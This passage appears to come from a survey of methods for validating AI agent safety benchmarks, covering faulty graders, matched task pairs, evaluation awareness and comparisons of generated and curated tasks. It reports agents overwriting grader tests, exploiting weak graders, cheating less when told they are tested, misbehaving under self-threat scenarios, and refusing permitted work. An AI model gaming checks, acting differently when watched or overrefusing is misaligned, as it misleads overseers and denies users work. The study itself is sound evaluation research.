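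Zhu and colleagues' checklist separates two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the grader indicates success. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The researchers confirmed their findings with experiments. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, an agent could overwrite the grader's test files and score 100% without solving anything.

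The checklist also asks developers to investigate surprising pilot results, and doing so exposed a flaw in CVE-Bench. Agents kept succeeding at an attack meant to make a web application contact a forbidden server, because they could reach that server directly over the shared network. Closing this shortcut cut their success rate by 10%. For a safety test, the definition of task validity should also require that an unsafe result means the agent chose the harmful action, and that a safe result means it could have chosen that action but didn't.

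Graders are a frequent weak point even in recent benchmarks. *Veritas* (2026) confirmed defects in three recent benchmarks by running their official graders on test submissions. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 graders accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. In DeepSWE, 36 of 106 graders gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of code missing. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge, and on 72 of 500 tasks the judge gave a different verdict when rerun on the same input. None of these is a safety benchmark, but safety benchmarks use the same three kinds of grader.

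A sound grader can still reward the wrong thing if the agent finds a shortcut. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* They counted a run as positive only if the test setup gave away a shortcut or scored the run wrongly, and the score then overstated the ability the task was meant to measure. In AutoLab, 24 of 36 runs were positive. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to produce a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. It got full marks for submitting a published optimal design, with no sign that it had searched for one itself.

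With only 36 runs, the true share of AutoLab runs with shortcuts could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The labels may also contain errors because they came from a language model, GPT-5.5. On 53 runs from another benchmark that people had labeled, GPT-5.5 flagged 31, of which 29 were real cases, and missed nine others. Elsewhere, the rate was 67.0% for Frontier Science and at most 21.7% for every other group of runs, including five with none. How often shortcuts occur depends on the benchmark, so a developer can't assume a typical rate.

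In a safety test, most shortcuts would make the agent look safer than it is. If an agent could read the grading script for the account review, it would learn that the script searches for the account number, and it could avoid detection by sending the number with a space in the middle. An agent can also score well without trying to cheat. Shao and colleagues describe a WildClawBench run in which an empty submission received full credit.

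Generation pipelines add their own defects. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) generates capability tasks, so a defect shows up as failure. A model writes a blueprint with the solution and the grading criteria, then builds the environment. A program then computes the right answer from the finished environment, because the values in the blueprint may no longer match it. Many tasks still needed repair. In the harder of two configurations, 57% of 350 candidates were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning it averaged below 30% success over eight runs. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained and 39% of them were hard.

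The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to about 109. Noronha and colleagues dropped only 70 tasks altogether, so at least 20 more must have become easier once repaired. If the repairs didn't give agents hints, at least 45% of the tasks that had looked hard were hard because of a faulty environment, answer or grader. Human inspectors checked every remaining task. The team also had a rule against sending a valid task back for repair just because agents failed it, which avoids the bias of filtering by outcome.

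*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sequence of tool calls and has a model invent a customer-service request that requires it. A second agent then tries to solve the task, using as hints the correct tool calls in scrambled order with some details missing. If it fails, the pipeline generates the task again. Keren and colleagues tested this check on older, human-written tasks that other researchers had already corrected. Among 50 airline tasks, the check rejected all 8 that were faulty. Among 86 retail tasks, 9 were faulty, and 97% of the tasks that passed were valid.

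That 97% is high partly because about 90% of the retail tasks were valid before the check. The published figures imply that about two of the nine faulty tasks passed. If half the generated tasks were faulty and the check performed equally well, only about 79% of the tasks that passed would be valid. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only nine faulty tasks. The check also rejected 17% of the valid retail tasks and 25% of the valid airline tasks. If it tends to reject the harder ones, the remaining set will be too easy.

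Keren and colleagues also read all 15 finished tasks that no agent had solved and found every one valid. Unsolved tasks are a sensible place to look for faults in a capability test. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise samples 150 runs that scored as failures and sorts them into genuine agent failures, grader errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence. A safety audit that read only the runs marked unsafe would find false alarms but miss every broken task that produced a pass, so it also needs a sample of runs marked safe.

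The last step in TASTE deliberately makes valid tasks harder. A model rewrites the simulated customer to be vaguer and less cooperative, and adds decoys such as a fully booked flight on the right route. This cut success rates by 36% to 55% when Gemini 3 did the rewriting. The added difficulty may be relevant to customer service, since handling vague customers is arguably part of the work. But in a privacy test, the same rewriting could lower the leak rate simply because fewer agents finished the task.

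### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can separate several of these causes by giving the agent matched versions of one task. The simplest match pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart, as AgentHarm does, so that an agent that refuses everything no longer gets full marks. *V³AST-Bench* adds a "capability twin", which supplies whatever permission or prerequisite the risky task lacks. If the agent completes the twin, it had the skills the task requires.

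Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, go further and vary two features independently: how alarming the request sounds, and whether the agent is allowed to carry it out. From each openly harmful task, a language model writes three siblings with the same topic, tools and workflow. The facts that settle what is allowed, such as who owns an address, may only come to light while the agent works. For the account review, the four versions might look like this:

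| | The action is allowed | The action is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| The request sounds routine | "Send the full review to our finance chief." | "Send the full review to our partner." The partner is an outsider with no clearance. |
| The request sounds alarming | "Dump the customer's bank details to this outside address." The details are invented, and the address is the firm's own test server. | "Leak the customer's bank details to a rival firm." |

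A careful agent should act differently on the two versions in each row, which sound alike but differ in what the agent is allowed to do. It should treat the two versions in each column the same, because they differ only in how they sound.

Human annotators checked 2,787 such families, and 97.0% to 99.7% of their judgments were favorable, depending on the criterion. Yang and colleagues then ran 17 combinations of model and agent software on 1,000 families, or 4,000 tasks. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 each avoided harm in 99.5% of the tasks that sounded routine but were forbidden, so their unsafe rates on these tasks would be the same. But GPT-5.5 completed only 28.7% of the tasks that sounded alarming but were allowed, while Kimi K3 completed 58.7%. A version of Qwen3.8-27B without the usual safeguards completed 90.2% of those allowed tasks but avoided harm in only 66.4% of the forbidden ones.

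Low completion of alarming-sounding tasks shows oversensitivity to wording only if the agent does better when the same job sounds routine. The main results pool task success over all four versions, but they still imply a minimum completion rate for the routine, allowed tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 handled 80.3% of all tasks correctly and 40.4% of those that sounded alarming but were allowed. Assuming each version had roughly the same number of scored runs, it must have completed at least 81% of the routine, allowed tasks, even if it handled every forbidden task correctly. Alarming wording therefore cut its completion rate by half or more.

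For GPT-5.5, the same arithmetic gives a minimum of only 35%, not far above 28.7%. Other evidence suggests that GPT-5.5 was refusing work it could do. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model to revise an agent's reasoning just before each action. With this addition and the same tools, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the alarming but allowed tasks and still avoided harm in 99.5% of the routine-sounding forbidden ones.

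The results also include a clear case of a weak model looking safe. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, avoided harm in 78.7% of the routine-sounding forbidden tasks, compared with 71.6% for the larger Granite-3.3-8B. But it handled only 2.6% of all tasks correctly, even though a sensible refusal counts as correct on forbidden tasks. That overall rate means it handled at most about 6% of the routine-sounding forbidden tasks correctly. So in at least 70% of them, it did no harm but also did nothing that the judge recognized as a proper response.

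Testing only with openly harmful requests would have overstated some models' safety. DeepSeek V4 Flash acted unsafely in 17.8% of the forbidden tasks that sounded routine, but its pooled safety score implies that it did so in at most 9.4% of those that sounded alarming.

### Adding a hazard to a task that works

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe a generator called SCOPE-Gen that pairs an ordinary computer task with a hazardous version of it. Four different language models write the instruction, the starting files, the grader, and a set of finished results to test the grader on. One of those results is correct and the others contain realistic mistakes. If e is the grader's score, s₀ the starting state, s⁺ the correct result and s⁻ any of the flawed ones, the task passes only if

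e(s₀) = 0, e(s⁺) = 1 and e(s⁻) < 1.

The first condition would have caught the grader that gave full credit to an empty submission. Next, the pipeline adds one of five hazards, such as a fake login page or a malicious instruction in a note, while keeping the user's goal and the original grader the same. A second program checks for unsafe actions after every step, because an agent could trigger the hazard and then undo the visible damage before the end. The agent must still be able to finish the task safely. Failure on the ordinary version therefore suggests a lack of skill, while an agent that completes that version but triggers the hazard in the other has a safety problem.

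Kang and colleagues used the pairs to train an agent, so they tested it on two other benchmarks, OSWorld for capability and OS-BLIND for avoiding harm when an innocent request leads into danger. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on ordinary tasks alone raised its success rate on OSWorld from 41.8% to 49.0%, but raised the share of OS-BLIND cases in which it avoided harm only from 5.0% to 6.7%. Adding examples of working safely around hazards raised that share to 13.0%, and adding 81 examples of refusal as well raised it to 66.3%.

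The jump reflects how often agents stop more than how careful they are. Kang and colleagues point out that OS-BLIND gives the same credit for finishing safely, refusing, and failing by accident. But weak agents don't always look safe. OpenCUA-7B completed only 28.9% of the OSWorld tasks, yet it avoided harm in just 1.7% of the OS-BLIND tasks, presumably because the harmful steps there are easy to carry out.

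*OSGuard* (2026) uses a similar design. It keeps the original OSWorld instructions, adds a hazard to the environment, leaves a safe way to complete the task, and adds safety checks to the original success test. A run can then count as a safe completion or an unsafe one, and a run in which the agent does nothing counts as neither.

### What pairing cannot fix

Completing the ordinary version of a task shows that the agent has the skills for that version, but the hazardous version may require more. To get past a fake login page, for instance, an agent has to notice the wrong web address and know how to reach the real site. If it stops, the tester still doesn't know why. *V³AST-Bench* acknowledges that needless refusal and inability can produce the same failed completion, and its grader doesn't separate them. Someone has to read the runs to tell them apart, and even then the agent's stated reason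 may not be the real one.

The versions of a task may also differ in more than the intended feature. In SCOPE-Gen, some hazards change the text that the agent receives, for example by giving it login details that it doesn't need or telling it to read a note. In AgentBoundary, alarming language could also make a permitted request harder to understand, so agents might complete fewer requests out of confusion as well as caution. Adding equally long but neutral text to the ordinary version would help to separate the two effects.

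Even a well-matched task can measure something other than safety if its grader is bad. SCOPE-Gen's detector for fake pop-up windows counts any click inside the window as unsafe, which would include a click on its close button or an accidental click. In AgentBoundary, a language model scores each run from 0 to 3, and 2 is a pass. Human scores for the risk of the agent's actions came within one point of the model's in 96.7% of comparisons, but a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail.

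If the generator is wrong about what is allowed, the error is even harder to detect. The generator puts the line between "allowed" and "forbidden" in the wrong place for the whole family, but the contrast between the four versions still looks clean. The annotators' favorable judgments help only if the annotators know the privacy rules.

Matched tasks also have the same coverage as the tasks they start from. About half of AgentBoundary's 1,000 test families concern cybercrime, so its averages reflect that field more than any other. A matched pair can show that the bank details, rather than the mail program, changed what the agent did, but it can't show how often an agent in a real office would come across such a file.

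## Do agents behave differently because a scenario looks artificial?

A task can look artificial even if its environment works and its grader is sound. In the account review, the shared folder might hold only three files, all created in the same minute, and the manager's email might explain things that any colleague would already know. An agent could infer from these clues that the customer doesn't exist and that a leak would hurt nobody. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

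Artificiality distorts an unsafe rate only if it changes what the agent does. Let s be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, and r the share of real jobs in which it does. Let u₁ be its unsafe rate when it suspects a test, and u₀ its rate when it doesn't. If the tasks otherwise resemble the real jobs, then

measured rate − real rate = (s − r) × (u₁ − u₀).

Suppose the agent suspects a test in 60% of runs of the account review but in only 10% of real office jobs. It leaks the bank details 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The measured leak rate is then 11%, while the rate in real jobs is 18.5%. If suspicion didn't affect the leak rate, the two rates would match no matter how crude the scenario was.

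Three claims are easy to confuse: that people find a scenario unrealistic, that a model can tell it is a test, and that the model acts differently for that reason. Human ratings of realism don't measure any term in the formula. Experiments on whether models recognize tests provide evidence about s and r, but only experiments on behavior provide evidence about the difference between u₁ and u₀.

### How realistic people find the scenarios

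Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, collected human ratings for a benchmark of 904 scenarios about honesty, manipulation, scheming and other aspects of alignment. Some scenarios came from Bloom and some from exploratory runs with Petri. Petrova and Burden wrote others by hand, drawing on documented incidents and on earlier attempts to make models misbehave. People reviewed every machine-generated scenario for realism and difficulty before it went into the benchmark.

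A hundred participants then rated 100 of the scenarios from 1 to 5, with five raters per scenario. Petrova and Burden call the average, 4.10, "overall realism", but it combines ratings of five qualities. Three of these are distinct from realism, namely whether the user's intent is clear (4.35), whether the situation matters (4.23) and whether the scenario tests the behavior it claims to (4.17). Real requests are often unclear, so a high clarity rating could count against realism. The two qualities closest to the usual meaning of realism scored lower, with 3.91 for how natural the exchange felt and 3.86 for how likely it was in real use. Petrova and Burden attribute the 3.86 partly to scenarios that were designed to attack the model and never meant to look typical.

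The study recorded where each scenario came from but doesn't report ratings or model scores by source, so it can't show whether people find Bloom's or Petri's scenarios less realistic than the hand-written ones. The raters also saw no real conversations for comparison, so the score an ordinary chat log would get is unknown.

Even if participants gave the scenarios a perfect rating, a model might still recognize them as tests. Each participant judged about five scenarios, whereas a model may have been trained on thousands of published tests. The 24 models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on "evaluation awareness", one of the benchmark's 37 behaviors, but that score reflects how appropriately a model behaves in scenarios about being tested, not whether it recognized the other scenarios as tests.

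### How well models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones. The 413 test transcripts came from 13 benchmarks, including ones that developers use in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. The 333 real transcripts included public chat logs and coding sessions that users had shared. The model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the interaction served a practical need or assessed the model, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

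The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

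This is good evidence that models can tell many tests from real use, but the figures probably overstate how well an agent detects tests during a job. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, because a model that correctly identifies a test when asked may not do so without being asked. The test transcripts were also mostly short questions and answers, while much of the real material came from coding sessions, so a model could do fairly well just by telling these two formats apart.

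The models also often mistook real work for a test. In a separate experiment, six models each used two fixed questions to judge about 50 real transcripts from each of the six models. The average score was about 0.5, so they labeled real work as a test roughly half the time. If agents make this mistake as often when nobody asks them, r is well above zero, and artificial tests distort the unsafe rate less than the AUROC figures alone suggest.

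Whether a model identifies a task as a test also depends on the question it is asked. On transcripts from SWE-bench, which consists of real software issues, and GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said the motive was to measure a model, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it chose a test in more than 89% of cases. A model may recognize the source of a task and still treat the work as worth doing properly.

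*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence from inside the models, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In all six models studied, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But probes for deception sometimes react to high-stakes vocabulary or role-play instead, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a critique of research on misalignment. A probe for tests could similarly react to the subject matter of the prompts rather than to whether they are tests.

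None of these experiments compares machine-generated tests with human-written ones, so they can't show which are easier to recognize. Models can recognize tests based on human writing, since they recognize SWE-bench, which uses software issues that people reported. They may also know old public benchmarks from their training data, which would not include a freshly generated task.

One result suggests that a generator's style could matter. In the experiment with six models, all the transcripts came from real use, yet those written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.41 on average and those written by Gemini scored 0.60. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, and Li and colleagues traced this mainly to writing style rather than to the users' requests. However, these were an assistant's replies, and the emails and files in a generated task might not reveal their origin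 in the same way.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

System cards now often report evaluation awareness. The clearest signs come from the reasoning that models write out before they act. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 the independent evaluator Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about tests in up to a third of its runs on scheming. They also cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of transcripts mentioning a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that the finished model often recognized when it was being tested.

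Forkast reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at high reasoning effort. Apollo concluded, in a statement quoted by Transformer, that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on awareness.

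The November card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar scores on most alignment tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean that OpenAI is losing ground. In the earlier example, this would be true if s rose from 60% to 80% while the measured leak rate stayed at 11% and u₁ stayed at 5%, because the formula implies that u₀ would have risen from 20% to 35%. But if u₁ and u₀ are equal, an unchanged score means unchanged behavior, so the argument depends on the gap between them, which has to be measured separately.

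Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't measure how much a scenario's artificial look changes the model's behavior. A model can recognize a test without saying so, and Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without written reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time. Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't can also mislead. A file called "CONFIDENTIAL bank details" might make an agent both more suspicious and more careful, so the suspicious runs would be safer even if suspicion itself had no effect. Discarding every run that mentions a test would then remove more of the obvious hazards and leave subtle ones overrepresented.

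In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, also from November, Anthropic tries to connect awareness of a test with action. An investigator model reviews transcripts from an automated behavioral audit using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

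This is closer to the behavioral claim than a count of mentions is, but it isn't an estimate of u₁ − u₀. The choice might be a refusal to leak a file or just a remark that the situation looks staged. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no indication of how much awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. Estimating the difference would require running the same task with only the awareness changed.

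Researchers have tested whether test awareness affects behavior partly by steering models, which means strengthening or weakening the internal signal associated with that awareness while keeping the prompt the same. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, Hua and colleagues, and Anthropic in which steering shifted safety-relevant behavior. This is direct evidence that test awareness can affect behavior, as long as steering doesn't also disturb something else, such as general caution. As a control, researchers can change an unrelated signal by the same amount to help rule that out.

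Another way to study this is to tell the model that the scenario is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) added one line to the prompt of a honeypot, an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat, saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. It had little or no effect on the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Results from older models may therefore be a poor guide to newer ones.

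Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some runs without the line. If it suspected one in 40% of those runs, and cheated in them as rarely as it did when told it was being tested, its cheating rate in the other 60% would be 52%, close to Fable 5.1's. The 40% figure is hypothetical, since nobody measured how often the model suspected a test. The line may also work as a reminder to behave well. A sentence warning that a manager reviews the agent's work would help distinguish a response to testing from a response to being watched, which also happens in real offices.

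The experiment covered one honeypot, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Some further observations agree with its result. In the same group's benchmark, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments, and its average cheating rate was about 10%, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task, and its general tendency to exploit weak graders seemed similar to Opus 5.5's. A model that avoids obvious traps but takes less obvious shortcuts will look safer in a honeypot test than it is, although one ordinary task is weak evidence of this pattern.

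Awareness that a scenario is artificial can also make a model look worse. Li and colleagues note that an agent may misbehave because it realizes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Gupta and colleagues add that apparent deception may be role-play, in which the model continues the story the prompt seems to call for. If a scenario introduces an AI assistant, a threat to shut it down and a compromising secret, blackmail is the obvious way to continue the story. In such cases u₁ is higher than u₀, and a test that looks artificial overstates the danger.

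### Filtering for realism

A developer can try to reduce s by removing whatever makes a scenario look fake. Petri now has realism filters, in which a model judges whether the auditor's material could plausibly come from real use. The auditor can then revise a tool result or message that looks staged before the tested agent sees it. The filters suit Petri well because its auditor improvises, and a single odd detail can spoil the rest of a run.

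But the filter is also a language model, and it may favor text that models rate as natural. Generated office email tends to be complete and well organized, while real email is full of half-sentences and references to conversations the reader never saw, which a model might mark down as errors. Mixing in real messages would show whether the filter rates them above generated ones. Judging by the false alarms in *EvalDetectBench*, a filter that relied on the same two questions would mistake about half of real work for a test and reject it.

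A successful filter should make the tested agent recognize the test less often, so the developer has to measure recognition in that agent before and after filtering. A better realism score or a higher rate of unsafe behavior isn't enough to show that the filter worked. For example, to make the account review more natural, the auditor might rename "customer bank details" as "appendix C", and the agent might then leak the page because it never noticed what was on it. The leak rate would rise even if the agent had never suspected a test in either version. Keeping the hazard equally visible in both versions and recording whether the agent saw it would distinguish leaks caused by missing the hazard from leaks caused by not suspecting a test.

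### Starting from real work

Another remedy is to build tests from real usage. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the assistant's last reply and having the new model write its own. The user's words are authentic, but the earlier replies still come from an older model. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages, the identity of the original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance in how test-like the transcript seemed, with no steady decline as they replaced more. For measuring awareness, they recommend real transcripts from models in the same family as the one being tested, and the same precaution makes sense here.

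OpenAI has extended the idea to agents. Its card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misbehavior based on simulating internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Most real traffic contains no hazard, which limits its use in safety tests. If a developer adds a customer's bank details to a genuine report, those details may be the only part that looks staged. Developers also still have to simulate the tools for any action that could do real damage.

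*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 35 scenarios in which an agent doing routine work discovers a threat to itself or its goals, along with an opportunity to respond improperly. The scenarios cover seven industries, including finance, healthcare and law, chosen from Anthropic's research on where people already use AI at work. This is a sensible way to choose industries because it directs the tests to places where agents operate, but it doesn't ensure that any particular scenario resembles the work there. Zhang and colleagues devised the threats and opportunities themselves, and revised each scenario until they considered it realistic.

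The scenarios have other features meant to keep the agent from recognizing a test. The agent learns of the threat through its tools, for example by reading email, and the scenarios avoid the artificial urgency of earlier tests. But some details could have the opposite effect. In the office scenario, the instructions tell the agent that it is in live production and "not in a test or review context", which few employers would write. The emails then reveal that the agent is running in a sandbox trial. After the agent finishes its tasks, a message tells it that its communications have been reviewed, and it gets another chance to act. Running the scenario without the statement about live production would show whether that statement raises or lowers the agent's suspicion.

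The simulated workplace alone provokes little misconduct. In a control condition with both the threat and the opportunity removed, none of the ten models misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs. With both present, the rates ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The control can't show whether models respond to the planted threat as a real temptation or as a cue to play a part.

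Zhang and colleagues also had a model check each agent's reasoning for awareness of the threat, awareness of the opportunity, recognition that using it would be wrong, and a justification for the chosen action. They did not include a check for whether the agent suspected a test. Sonnet 4.6 met all four criteria in 99.8% of responses, which is consistent with an agent that understood the situation and declined to exploit it, but also with one that recognized the test. Sonnet 4.6's ability to recognize tests can't show which explanation is right, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has nearly the same ability (an AUROC of 0.87 in *EvalDetectBench*, compared with 0.88 for Sonnet 4.6) but misbehaved in most AM-Bench runs, while Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did.

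## How should generated and curated tasks be compared?

To find out whether generated tasks can replace human-written ones, developers can run the same models on both and compare the scores, but the result is easy to misread. The scores may differ because one team built a clumsier mail server, for example, or match even though the two sets test different risks.

### Four ways for two sets to agree

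Two sets may give the same unsafe rate, rank models in the same order, relate in the same way to other measurements, or cover the same risks. Agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. Suppose three models leak private data at these rates on a curated version of the account-review test and on three generated versions:

| Tasks | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
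| Curated | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Generated, shifted | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Generated, reversed | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Generated, attachments only | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The shifted set ranks the models in the same order as the curated set, but every leak rate is 15 points higher. A buyer could use it to choose a model but not to estimate how many leaks to expect. The reversed set has the same average leak rate as the curated set, 20%, but would lead the buyer to choose the wrong model. The attachments-only set matches the curated rates exactly, but it tests only email attachments, so a fourth model that leaks only in other ways would look safe.

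Real benchmarks can also agree on ranking but differ in coverage. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) chose prompts for each model based on its earlier answers. They tested this on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, and came close to the full ranking (a rank correlation above 0.90) with 99.9% fewer prompts. That is about six prompts per model, too few to cover all the categories.

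A strong correlation between two sets is also weak evidence of how either relates to a third measurement. Suppose models' scores on the two sets correlate at 0.70, and the curated scores correlate at 0.60 with leaks in real office work. Mathematically, the correlation between the generated scores and real leaks could then be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99.

### A design that changes only the origin

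A fair comparison starts with a blueprint, which is a table of the risks and settings to cover and the number of tasks for each. A blueprint for private data might cross four kinds of data with five kinds of recipient and three ways of sharing, for 60 combinations. If human writers and the generator each produce five base scenarios per combination, each set has 300 base scenarios and neither overrepresents one kind of leak. The blueprint should also fix the share of tasks that have a safe way to complete them and the share in which the agent has permission to go ahead, because both affect the unsafe rate regardless of who writes the tasks.

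The human writers and the generator should get the same brief, and both sets of tasks should go through the same checks and filters. If the developer drops generated tasks that every pilot model handles safely but keeps such tasks in the curated set, the filter alone could produce the whole difference between the sets. The comparison also needs several human writers and several generator models, because a study that compares one model's tasks with one expert's can't separate the effect of machine writing from that expert's habits.

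Generated and curated tasks should run in the same environment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a possible starting point. It tests prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page are meant to take over the agent. It has four simulated workplaces, including an office and a bank, and anyone can add tasks to them. Each task lists the tool calls needed to solve it, so a researcher can put the hazard in something the agent has to read. Doing this for both sets of tasks would give agents a similar chance of encountering the hazard in each.

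AgentDojo also shows that a curated benchmark can contain machine-written material. People designed its tasks, but GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus helped write the dummy data around them, such as emails and calendar entries, which people then inspected. Researchers comparing generated and curated tasks should therefore state which parts a machine wrote. They could begin with generated requests and hazards in an office that both sets share, then let the generator write the office and the grader too. If the two sets agree until that change, the generated office or grader is the likely cause of the disagreement.

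The generated and curated sets must be run with the same models, tools, grader and scaffold (the software that passes tool results to the model and carries out its actions). Testers should run each task the same number of times and mix the two sets in random order, so that a company's update to a hosted model affects both. They should also analyze the results by task family, for example by resampling whole families.

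Human reviewers should see the tasks in random order, in the same format, with no label showing who wrote them. They should also guess each task's origin. If the sets are equally large and the guesses are right much more than half the time, the reviewers' ratings may partly reflect what they think of machine writing.

Even two sets of tasks from the same source will give somewhat different results, so the comparison needs a baseline. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and repair security flaws in software. It has 100 public tasks and 150 private ones, all made by the same process. The pass rates of eleven agents differed between the two sets by 2.7 percentage points on average, and the rank correlation was 0.82. The same four agents took the top four places on both sets, but Gemini 4 Argon led on the public tasks, while Claude Opus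 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for first on the private ones. Although this is a capability test, it shows that two sets can have different winners even when they were made in the same way. Researchers can obtain a baseline for their own tasks by splitting each set into random halves and comparing the halves as they would compare the full sets.

### The same scenarios in two pipelines

A joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea shows how much the implementation can matter. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results. The test consists of 12 routine jobs in which nobody attacks the agent. In one, the agent must send a meeting summary to people at another company without revealing that its own firm may sue them. Each institute developed six of the jobs, and both ran all 12 on the same three models,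 ten times each.

The institutes agreed on the scoring criteria and used the same model as judge and simulated user, but built their pipelines independently. In Singapore's pipeline, the simulated user talked to the agent directly, whereas in Korea's, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question. The simulated services and the limits on run length also differed.

On Singapore's six scenarios, Model B met every criterion for both correctness and safety in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. The gap came almost entirely from correctness, since B was fully safe in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98% of Korea's. Among the three models, B had the highest share of fully correct runs in Singapore's pipeline and the lowest in Korea's.

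The safety rankings were more stable. Model B was fully safe most often in both pipelines, on both institutes' scenarios. On Singapore's scenarios, the order of models A and C depended on the pipeline. A was fully safe in 52% of runs and C in 55% in Singapore's pipeline, compared with 57% and 48% in Korea's. With about 60 runs per model, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

The pipelines also differed in how often agents reached the risky step. The institutes marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never took the action it depended on. On Korea's scenarios, this applied to 2.5% of the criteria for Model C in Singapore's pipeline and 19.1% in Korea's. Part of the difference may come from the run limits. Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs on these scenarios, eight of them by Model C, because the agent didn't finish in time, while Korea excluded none.

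Both institutes used the same scenarios, so the origin of the scenarios can't explain Model B's 23-point gap. Several other features differed at once, and we can't tell from the results which of them mattered. Grading may also have contributed, because human reviewers agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria they checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. If one institute had generated its tasks by machine and the other had written them by hand, readers might naturally have blamed the generator for the gap.

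### Looking for differences between the sets

To separate a general shift in the unsafe rate from a change in how models compare, researchers can extend the Rasch model:

log-odds of an unsafe action = θ + αg + γg + u.

Here θ is the model's tendency to act unsafely on curated tasks, g is 1 for a generated task and 0 for a curated one, and u is the effect of the task's family. The shift α applies to all models, while γ, the model-by-origin interaction, is an extra shift specific to each model. The γ's average to zero across models. If every γ is zero, the generated tasks may elicit more unsafe actions than the curated ones, but the models rank in the same order on both.

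AgentDojo gives an example of an interaction, although the tasks differ in version rather than origin. On the benchmark's leaderboard, the standard attack succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 7.3% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version for the Inspect testing framework, the rates were 31.4% and 8.5%. GPT-4o's rate fell by 16 points while Claude's rose slightly, so a shift common to both models can't explain the results. The Inspect version uses a later release of the tasks, and NIST, the US standards agency, says its staff fixed bugs in the default scenarios when they extended the benchmark. The software may therefore not be the only cause of the differences.

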